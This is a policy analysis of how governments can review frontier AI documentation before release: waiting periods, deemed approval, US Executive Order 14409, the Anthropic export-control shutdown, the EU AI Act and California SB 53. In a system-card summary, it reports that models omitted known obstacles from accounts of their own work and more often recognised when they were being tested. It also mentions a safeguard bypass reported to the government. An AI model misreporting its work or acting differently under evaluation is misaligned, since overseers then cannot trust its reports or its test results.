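# Review of frontier AI documentation before release: prior approval, waiting periods and rights of objection

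## What is reviewed and how a review can be set up

Developers of the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, write documents that describe what harm a model could help cause, how the company tested for it and which safeguards it added. Where no law intervenes, the company alone decides whether this evidence is good enough for release. A government that wants a say in the decision can require its own approval first, however long that takes, or it can set a fixed period for objections, after which the release may go ahead. Regulators of securities, chemicals, drugs, mergers and electricity prices have faced the same choice and have not all decided the same way.

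### Frontier models and their documents

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines the term more narrowly, as a highly capable model, adaptable to a wide range of tasks, that could pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. The word "could" is deliberate, because a developer may not know what a model can do until it has tested it. The definition excludes narrow tools, even dangerous ones such as a program that searches for toxic molecules. The paper concedes that this definition is too imprecise for a statute and suggests a very large amount of training computation as a first approximation. Laws now use different criteria, based on training compute, company size or tested capability.

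Anderljung and colleagues also explain why a check might have to come before release. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and the developer struggles to prevent misuse once the public has a model. Models can also spread quickly to people who will remove the safeguards.

Companies record how they handle these risks in three kinds of document. One is the safety framework, a standing document on how a developer finds and limits severe risks across all its models. Google's framework sets thresholds of dangerous ability, called critical capability levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a passage in which Google commits to release a model that has reached such a level, or to use it internally on a large scale, only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the safety case adequate. Google therefore already practises a kind of prior approval,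 in which one part of the company applies and another reviews. The same evaluation gave the framework 12% for risk culture, but that score rates what Google has put in writing and is little evidence of how strict its reviewers are.

A model report describes a specific model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Developers call it a system card, and California calls it a transparency report. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026, covering two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It has chapters on training data, use of the models inside OpenAI, safeguards, and three kinds of dangerous ability (biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI judged that both models reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry.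 It also reported that both left known obstacles out of accounts of their own work more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's own safety framework defines "High" and "Critical", so a reviewer who reads only the model report accepts the company's thresholds without assessing them.

Anthropic's *System Card* of 1 September 2026 describes one model that the company releases in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different levels of safeguards. A regulator reviewing such a release would have to approve the model together with a particular set of safeguards.

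The safety case draws a conclusion from the findings. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". The developer states a claim, gives reasons for it and supports each reason with evidence, so that a critical reader can look for the weakest step. Of the three documents, the safety case most resembles an application, but the method is new. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers still lack adequate guidance on using the results of risk analysis in a safety case, and it is unclear whether safety cases suit a technology that changes this fast. A regulator who had to accept or reject a safety case today would have no settled standard for judging it.

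### Reading, testing and licensing

A regulator can read the documents, test the model or license the company, and it can do any of these without the others. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of AI governance, scores testing before release separately from approval or filing requirements. A jurisdiction can therefore earn the top tier for testing even if it doesn't require developers to ask for permission.

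Outside testing before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra found a fault that someone reading only OpenAI's documents might have missed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an assessment of the model's potential for biological misuse. SecureBio got access on 26 October and delivered its first findings on 30 October. With OpenAI's surrounding filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, although earlier models had refused them. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every request in that test. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused all along, so the fault was in an inner layer of protection and ordinary users would probably not have encountered it. SecureBio submitted its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later.

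Governments could introduce review in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first share their own test results, that independent bodies such as government AI safety institutes later run their own tests, and that regulators eventually decide on release. A regulator that found the results unconvincing could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training, then reconsider. California's SB 53 stops well short of giving regulators the decision on release. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that under the law, developers design and disclose their own risk management, and government bodies have powers to verify their claims.

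A licence can attach to an activity, such as the release of one model, or to the company that carries it out. A company licence reflects the holder's security and organisation more than any particular product. Anderljung and colleagues also discuss licences for development, since thieves can take a model before its release and staff may use it internally for months. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) proposes that developers make the safety case for release before development begins. With no model yet to test, that safety case could hardly be more than a plan. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing might be excessive for the systems of the time and reserved it for activities with a high risk of large-scale harm. OpenAI's "Critical" finding for GPT-6.2 brings that condition closer to being met, at least on the company's own scale.

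### Four rules for release

If a law requires developers to send their documents to a regulator, the regulator's power depends on which of four rules the law adopts.

The mildest form of review is notice-only filing, in which the developer must publish or submit a document but no waiting period or decision follows. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is an example. A stricter law bars release during a waiting period, and the government must go to court to block the release for longer.

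A waiting period with deemed approval is stricter still. The reviewer can block the release by objecting during this period, without going to a judge. If it stays silent, the release is legally approved. Poland has introduced this rule for selected business applications, and the Polish government's *Silent Approval Procedure* explains that an application is approved if there is no decision or objection by the deadline.

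Prior approval is the strictest rule. The developer may not proceed until the reviewer says yes. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to regulate frontier AI in this way, adds that the approval should rest on experiments that demonstrate the product's safety, which combines a decision on the documents with a demand for tests. (A review can also be voluntary, like the 30-day one under Executive Order 14409 in the United States.)

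Suppose a developer files a model report and a safety case on 1 March, and any waiting period lasts 30 days. An analyst working for the reviewer notices that the cyber tests left out an important kind of attack. The office is short of staff, so her memo sits in a queue, and the reviewer has not responded by midnight on 30 March.

| Rule | Result of the silence | What the reviewer could have done with the memo |
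|---|---|---|
| Notice-only filing | None; the developer could release the model from 1 March | Ask questions, or penalise a defective filing |
| Waiting period, then court | The developer may release the model on 31 March; nobody has approved it | Ask a judge to block the release |
| Deemed approval | The developer may release the model on 31 March and holds a legal permission | Object, and so block the release itself |
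| Prior approval | The developer must go on waiting | Refuse, or ask for the missing test |

If the reviewer doesn't respond, the model is released under every rule except prior approval. But if the memo had reached the right desk in time, the reviewer could have blocked the release on its own authority under deemed approval, while under the court rule it would have had to win a case. Deemed approval also gives the developer a permission that it can point to later and that the reviewer may need a specific legal power to revoke.

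Some laws treat silence as a refusal. *Silence is Golden?* (de Graaf and Hoogstra, 2013), which compares Dutch, German and French law, identifies two advantages of this rule. The applicant gets a decision to challenge in court, and the public interest that the licence is meant to protect stays protected in the meantime. In the 1990s, Spain's general rule became that silence meant approval, but there were so many exceptions that in practice it more often meant refusal.

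Deemed approval was a point of dispute in the making of the EU's 2006 Services Directive, which makes silent approval the default for many business licences. The European Commission wanted to spare applicants delay, cost and the arbitrary use of official powers. Critics in the legislative process warned that silent approval could endanger safety and public health and create legal uncertainty. The final text lets a member state depart from the default for "overriding reasons relating to the public interest", including the legitimate interests of third parties. De Graaf and Hoogstra note that this is close to circular, because the directive allows a licence requirement only where such reasons exist. A state could therefore argue that any licence it is allowed to require also qualifies for the exception.

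The same reasoning applies with some force to frontier models, since they would be reviewed because of the risk of severe harm, but it does not settle the matter. Some scholars read the directive as requiring a separate inquiry into whether silent approval would defeat the purpose of the licence. A state might conclude that it would not if the reviewer can still act after release, though this may be too late for a model that anyone can copy.

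### The review clock

The review clock is the set of rules on when a review period starts, stops, restarts and ends. Because of them, a 30-day period need not last 30 calendar days, and small differences in the rules can matter as much as the period's stated length.

The reviewer first checks that the filing is complete. De Graaf and Hoogstra explain that, under the Services Directive, the period must start no later than when the applicant submits a complete application. If the reviewer finds on 6 March that the imagined filing lacks an annex, and the developer supplies it on 9 March, then 9 March is day 1.

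The clock may also stop while information is missing. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Stopping and resetting the DA assessment period clock*, a law firm's note on building applications in New South Wales, describes a regulation from 2000. When another public body asked for more information, the clock stopped from the day the planning authority received the request until two days after the answer. In the imagined case, the reviewer asks for raw test results at the end of day 10 (18 March), and the clock resumes on 26 March, after the developer has answered.

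The reviewer may also extend the period. The Services Directive allows one extension, and only for a complex application. The authority must give the applicant its reasons before the original period expires. If the reviewer in the example takes an extra 15 days, the period expires on 29 April, the sixtieth day counting 1 March as the first.

It is harder to decide whether an amendment should restart the clock. If the developer changes the safeguards on 20 April and the law requires a restart, a new 30-day period runs to 19 May. This could easily happen. According to SecureBio's assessment, OpenAI sent it updated launch candidates on 6 November, eleven days before release. Restarting a 30-day period on that date would have extended it to 5 December. Such a rule penalises a developer for fixing a fault that testers have found. Without a restart, the reviewer may have spent most of its time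 on a version that has since been replaced. A law could restart the clock only for changes that increase risk, but someone would then have to decide which changes those are.

Provisions for pausing a review period can change how the review rule works. A reviewer that can pause the period as often as it likes has something close to the power of prior approval. If the period can't be paused at all, a developer may be tempted to withhold an unfavorable result and wait for the period to end.

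### Proof, objections and the courts

All four rules require the developer to hand over documents. Lawyers distinguish this duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In the imagined filing, the developer has produced its test results, but they don't show whether the model could carry out the attack that nobody tested. Under prior approval, the developer normally has to persuade the reviewer, so the model stays off the market. If the government has to sue, it must persuade a judge, so the same doubt favours release. Under deemed approval, the statute has to specify whether the reviewer may object simply because the developer has failed to show that the model is safe, or only if the reviewer can show that it is dangerous.

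Evidence about frontier models may often be inconclusive. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as finding more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, meaning that the newer model more often appeared to recognise when it was being tested. This makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. More documents from the developer would not necessarily remove the doubt, so the outcome of a review could depend on which side has the duty to persuade.

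The burden of objection is what an objector must show, and to whom, to delay or stop a release. The objector need not be the reviewer, since some laws also give competitors, customers or members of the public a right to oppose a filing. De Graaf and Hoogstra point out that silent approval serves these third parties badly, because no official has considered their interests, which are harder to protect afterwards. Outsiders also need to see what they are objecting to, which is difficult when a safety case contains details of weapons or security measures. Anderljung and colleagues would restrict such information to a small number of officials.

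The dispute may then go to judicial review, where judges examine whether the reviewer acted lawfully and gave adequate reasons. They do not usually decide whether the product is safe. They have very little to examine if the reviewer stayed silent instead of giving a written refusal with reasons. EU law has a remedy for authorities that fail to act, but *Silence of the EU Authorities* (Eliantonio, 2020) stresses that the court rules on whether the inaction was lawful, and the silence does not count as approval or refusal.

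National law can put more pressure on a slow authority. The European e-Justice Portal describes one country's procedure for environmental cases, in which an applicant sends a notice of default and gives the authority two more weeks to decide. After that, the authority owes a daily penalty, up to 1,442 euros in total, and the applicant can ask a court to force a decision. The penalty would be negligible to a large AI developer. The court order would matter more, although the authority could still refuse approval.

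Four questions make it possible to compare regimes from very different industries:

1. What does silence by the reviewer mean: permission, refusal, a longer wait, or nothing at all?
2. How does the clock run, and who can stop, restart or extend it?
3. Who must prove what, and who loses if the evidence is inconclusive?
4. Who may object or appeal, and what can a court order?

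## The 30-day voluntary review in the United States

Since June 2026 the US government has offered to examine frontier models before release, and developers may decline. President Trump established the review on 2 June by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). An executive order directs federal agencies. It cannot impose rules on companies unless a statute already gives the government that power, as the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Within weeks of the signing, the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited the release of one of its own at the government's request.

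### What the order offers

Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a secret benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A model that scores above a threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) considers it significant that this role went to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian standards body. It also warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, although the order lets them ask while the model is still in development.

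The definition is based only on cyber ability, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. This benchmark doesn't test for faults like the weakness that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards. The order also concerns access to the model itself and doesn't mention safety frameworks, model reports or safety cases. However, the Congressional Research Service expects in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that participating companies may face probing questions about training data and the results of their own adversarial tests.

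The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for this access. Under it, a developer can let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Many press accounts describe this as 30 days before public release, including the summary of CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) and Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. The Congressional Research Service reads the text correctly and gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of trusted partners.

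Access under the order therefore has three stages. If a developer gave the government access on 1 March and allowed the full 30 days, a bank or power company could receive the model on 31 March, and the public would get it later, on a date the developer chose. The order sets no minimum gap between release to partners and release to the public.

Thirty days is also the maximum, so a developer could offer five. The period is counted back from the developer's planned release date, and the order has no rules for pausing, extending or restarting it. Nothing in the order prevents the release if the agencies have not finished by that date, or even if they have found a serious danger. The developer does not have to prove that the model is safe, and the agencies do not decide whether it can be released.

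Under the framework, developers and officials choose the trusted partners together, which gives the government a say in who gets early access. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, warned that this could expose companies in conflict with the administration to retaliation. The Tom's Hardware article that quotes him, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, notes that the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

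### How 90 days became 30

The 30-day period was a compromise. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* reports that a leaked draft in May gave the government 90 days, and cites a CNN report that some AI companies wanted 14. According to Tom's Hardware, an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory. Some Republican politicians went further and wrote to Trump to demand government approval of "potentially dangerous" systems.

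The White House seemed ready to issue the order in May but abruptly held it back. Hürriyet Daily News, citing Politico and other media, reports that the investor David Sacks, who had been Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, phoned Trump to object that the order would hinder innovation and help China in the competition over AI. When the 30-day version came out in June, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said it "gets the balance right". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, called it a step in the right direction but wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous releases.

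It is a little odd that companies fought over the length of the review, since a developer could still offer 14 days under a voluntary review of up to 90. They may have been bargaining over a mandatory draft, or they may have expected any figure in the order to become the norm. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra gives some idea of what the different periods would allow. SecureBio delivered its final report 18 days after getting access, too late for a 14-day review, and the report covered only biological risk.

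### What a developer or an outsider could challenge

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models, so an agency could not cite the 30-day review as a legal ground for making a developer wait. The disclaimer covers only Section 3, but the rest of the order creates no new licensing power either. Section 5(a) preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws.

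Under Section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. If the agencies ask for another two weeks on day 30, the developer may refuse, but it cannot sue them for breaking the order's time limit. A company that officials keep off the list of trusted partners cannot use the order to demand a place. A member of the public who thinks a model is dangerous cannot use the order to make the government review it or to make the developer submit it.

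What remains open to challenge is government action under some other law. The first test of this came ten days after the signing.

### The order that took Anthropic's models offline

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

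The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees and foreign nationals living in the United States. The company could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Amazon had warned the government of a way around Fable's safeguards, Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes how much this mattered. It says the company saw a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known flaws, and found that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, but four members of Congress from both parties also wanted to see the evidence. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asks Lutnick for the technical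 evaluations behind the order, the criteria for lifting it and the name of whoever would decide.

Accounts of the shutdown's length differ by a day because they use different end dates. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after the letter. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, 19 days after the letter, which matches De Mooy's "nineteen-day shutdown". The shutdown was shorter for some users of Mythos 5, because on 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The exemption did not cover Fable 5.

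Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

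Both grounds assume that using a model over the internet can count as exporting it. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer and never sees the model's weights or code. In 2016 the department wrote that potential access to a technology is not a release. Mayer Brown adds that three of the department's advisory opinions treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control, and that a pending bill would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it does not already have it.

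The department's best reply may be distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on large numbers of another model's answers to copy some of its abilities. But the *Harvard Law Review* essay points out that people can also, with effort, work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country still exclude finished programs. The order's breadth is even harder to defend. Mayer Brown accepts that the reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using that worry to restrict every foreign national in the world.

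Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the US government on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) summarises its claim that the government had exceeded its authority under the export-control act and other laws. Legion had few other arguments available, because the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts export-control decisions from the general statute on judicial review of federal agencies. Under that statute, a court can normally strike down a decision as arbitrary or badly reasoned. Without it, a challenger can mainly argue that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

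No judge ruled on that question. Legion dropped the case once access was restored, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The department can therefore use the same legal theory for another model.

Anthropic made promises in return for the withdrawal of the controls, which had covered two existing models. Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for its present and future models. Mint's *We'll begin restoring access tomorrow* quotes the letter via Reuters.

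### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, while Fable was still offline. It had shown the government what the models could do, and at the government's request it gave them first to a small group of partners, about 20 according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*.

Altman told employees in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview, according to *US Govt Requests OpenAI To Limit GPT-5.6 Rollout To Approved Partners*, which cites the technology news site The Information. The arrangement, as he described it, is closer to a licence than to the joint choice of partners in the executive order. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) reports that Altman also objected in a public post, saying he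 had nothing against extensive safety testing but did not like "the government picking the customers".

The government was stricter than OpenAI's own scale required. The Telegraph India's *Sol searching* reports that OpenAI found Sol, the strongest of the three models, did not reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

The Commerce Department had cleared a wide release by 8 July, according to *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026). The preview had lasted about 12 days, which De Mooy rounds up to two weeks. She notes that the episode left the most basic questions about the review period unanswered: when it starts, what justifies an extension and what happens when time runs out. The agencies had not yet finished the framework that might have answered them.

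### Whether the voluntary review works as an approval

Formally, the 30-day review is weaker than a notice-only filing, because developers do not have to submit anything. But in June and July 2026, the government's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic looked much more like prior approval. OpenAI held back the general release until the Commerce Department cleared it. When Lutnick announced the end of the controls on Fable, he said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

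When OpenAI agreed to the preview, it knew that the department had shut down a competitor's best models two weeks earlier with a single letter. De Mooy thinks the companies probably decided that resisting would hurt them more than complying. The evidence for this is circumstantial. OpenAI said it agreed because a limited start offered the best path to wide availability within weeks, and we don't know from either case what would have happened to a developer that refused. Even so, a request is hard to treat as optional when the agency making it can back it with criminal penalties. In June, Ropes & Gray had predicted a milder version of this, in which voluntary review becomes the expected standard as more companies join and those that stay out face informal pressure.

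However, the review does not give the developer permission it can rely on afterwards, as an approval would. Anthropic says it spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others, but the letter still arrived three days after release. A developer that completed the 30-day review would be in much the same position, because the order provides no legal protection for doing so.

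Export control is also an awkward substitute for a veto. It applies to foreign users, so a company that could reliably check nationality might keep serving Americans. It worked as a complete ban in June because Anthropic could not check users' nationality in time. Its legal basis is doubtful, so the threat could become much weaker if a developer won a court case against the department.

De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review such models before release, and proposes rules to make the process accountable. Reviews would have a maximum length, after which the developer could release the model by default. To restrict a model for longer, the government would have to name its legal authority and give written reasons, and the developer could appeal to a different part of government. These rules would turn the present arrangement into something like a waiting period. Making participation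 compulsory would require a statute, and bills in Congress would require an access period.

### The secret framework of August

On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework had been finished on time, but would not describe its contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had commented on a draft. tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report based on the American outlet Axios, lists what people expected the framework to cover: how a developer finds out whether its model qualifies, how the government protects trade secrets and guards against leaks by insiders, and which partners get early access. Most of these items come straight from the order, so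 little is known from them about what the agencies decided.

In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the document. They argued that secrecy favours the largest companies, as Stan (2026) reports in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*. The White House had shown it to selected firms, but not to most smaller and open-source developers.

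A company that has read the rules can schedule the review before launch and prepare for the questions, while a competitor that hasn't may discover late that its model is covered. The harm is probably limited, since few small developers are likely to have a model near the threshold and the order lets any developer ask whether its model is covered. The White House official also said the administration was working with many more companies than the three best-known ones. Open-source developers have more reason to worry, because if the government objects after release, they cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

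The official defended the secrecy by telling Axios that the White House would not necessarily publish a document just because it was unclassified, and that the criteria would go to the developers and researchers who need them. A better argument for keeping the benchmark secret is that foreign governments could learn from it which hacking abilities the United States fears most, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold.

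De Mooy agrees that some technical detail should stay classified. But she points out that the government has long published the key lengths that trigger export controls on encryption while keeping its assessment methods secret. With a similar public threshold for AI, developers would know when to expect a review. There is even less reason to keep the procedure secret, because an adversary would learn nothing about how to break into a computer from rules about when the 30 days begin or how a developer can dispute a finding.

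CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the administration had still not released the document.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company promises internal controls on its models during training and use, a team to check that they work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee both. The controls are to cover biological and chemical threats as well as cyber threats, while the benchmark in the June order covers only cyber. The promises are voluntary, and the Accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn them into law.

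None of these four layers lets the government decide whether a model is released. The auditor comes closest to an independent reviewer, but the company hires it, and it judges whether the company's controls work. A developer could keep every promise in the Accord and still release a model on the day it finished training.

The White House and the companies set dates at a meeting on 3 December, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors will therefore start work before the standards for the controls they check are due.

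Outsiders cannot easily tell which later models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, have gone through the 30-day review, because the order does not require the government or the developer to announce a review, its length or its result. De Mooy writes that soon after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to stop publishing its assessments. She asks for yearly figures on the number of models reviewed, the length of the reviews and their results. Until such figures exist, the public depends on what developers choose to put in their model reports or what officials tell journalists.

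## Filing without approval in the European Union and three US states

The European Union and California, unlike the US federal government, already have laws on frontier models, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Each of the four laws specifies which documents developers must write and when they must publish them or send them to an official. None requires developers to wait for an official to approve the contents, although the EU requires prior approval of the prospectus when a company sells shares to the public.

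### The EU's calendar

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with "systemic risk". A provider is the company that puts a model on the European market, usually the developer. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and Illinois. The provider must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and guard it against theft.

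The Act leaves the method largely open, and a separate document, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), gives the details. It is part of a wider code that nearly 1,000 participants helped develop, according to Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may sign the code or show in another way that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

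Article 52 of the Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs well ahead, so the notice can arrive long before the model is finished. A company that has signed the Code must confirm its safety framework within four weeks of the notice. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of the confirmation.

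The model report comes later, after a full risk assessment. A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code* lists a "justification for deployment" among the report's contents. This part resembles a safety case, since the developer explains why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and under which conditions that reasoning would fail. The AI Office must have the report by the time the model goes on the market. The developer can send it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer immediately sends an interim report with its reasons for going ahead.

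Suppose a developer new to these rules notifies the Commission on 3 May 2027. The developer has until 31 May to confirm its framework and until 7 June to give the AI Office access to it. If the developer releases the model on 6 September and uses the full delay, the complete report can arrive on 27 September, three weeks after release. Without the delay, the report may arrive on the day of release. In either case, the AI Office has no set period for objections.

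A signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or because new tools have made the model more capable. If the signatory is changing the model itself, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the changed version. It must then send the update to the AI Office within five business days. For its most capable models, a signatory must update the report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed. It must also assess its framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if the framework's adequacy is in doubt, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

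These rules avoid the question of whether an amendment should restart a waiting period. A developer that makes a late fix has to spend time redoing the assessment, but no new waiting period begins. The drawback is that the AI Office may receive a thorough account of a change that it had no opportunity to question.

Signatories also promise not to proceed with a model whose risks are unacceptable, but each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Code limits this freedom by expecting measures to match at least the state of the art in many cases. An official who still finds a company's criteria too loose has to use the powers in the AI Act.

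### What the Commission can do with a filing

When a provider notifies the Commission, Article 52 lets it dispute the classification by presenting "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. The provider has to persuade the Commission. The article sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not treat silence as acceptance. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model keeps its systemic-risk classification.

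The Commission can also put a model in the class on its own initiative, or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. A provider that objects can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The dispute is about which duties apply, so a provider that loses can still release its model without permission.

The Commission's other powers increase in severity. Article 91 lets it demand documents and further information. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, either to judge compliance when the documents are not enough or to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint outside experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 lets it ask the provider to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

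The Act calls all of these "requests", but a provider that refuses one, or gives misleading information in reply to a request under Article 91, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

If the analyst who noticed the missing cyber test worked at the AI Office, she could propose that the Commission ask for the test results and, if they were inadequate, have experts run the test. The Commission could still act if her memo sat in a queue for a month, because its powers have no deadline. But the developer could go on offering the model in the meantime, and the public would be using it.

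Developers have had to comply since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market before that date have until August 2027. The Commission could begin to enforce the rules only on 2 August 2026, and it is unclear how far it has used its powers in the few months since. The Act does not oblige it to announce a request for documents, and the AI Office may start with what the Act calls a "structured dialogue". If a provider offers during these talks to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter, so a serious dispute could end without an order to withdraw the model.

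Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights found in the EU's general law on product inspections. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the provider how to challenge it. It must also give the provider at least ten working days to respond before it acts. If the matter is too urgent for that, it must hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards. Under EU law, a measure like Lutnick's letter to Anthropic would have needed written grounds even in an emergency.

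A provider can challenge a Commission decision in the EU's General Court within two months, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it, so a provider that wants its model back on the market quickly must also ask for an interim order.

Outsiders have much weaker rights. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office that the provider is breaking the Act. Members of the public have no comparable right against a model provider, and could rarely challenge a decision in court, because EU law generally requires them to show that it concerns them directly and individually.

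### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first of the state laws. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places extra duties on "large" developers, with yearly revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a safety framework on catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

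The developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A system card is enough if it contains the required information. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. If none did, the developer can say so and still release the model.

The developer publishes both documents on its website, and the law does not require anyone in government to read them. California's Office of Emergency Services receives a confidential summary of the risks from the developer's internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The office must review reports of "critical safety incidents", which developers must send within 15 days of discovering an incident. If people are in imminent danger, developers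 must report the incident to a suitable authority within 24 hours.

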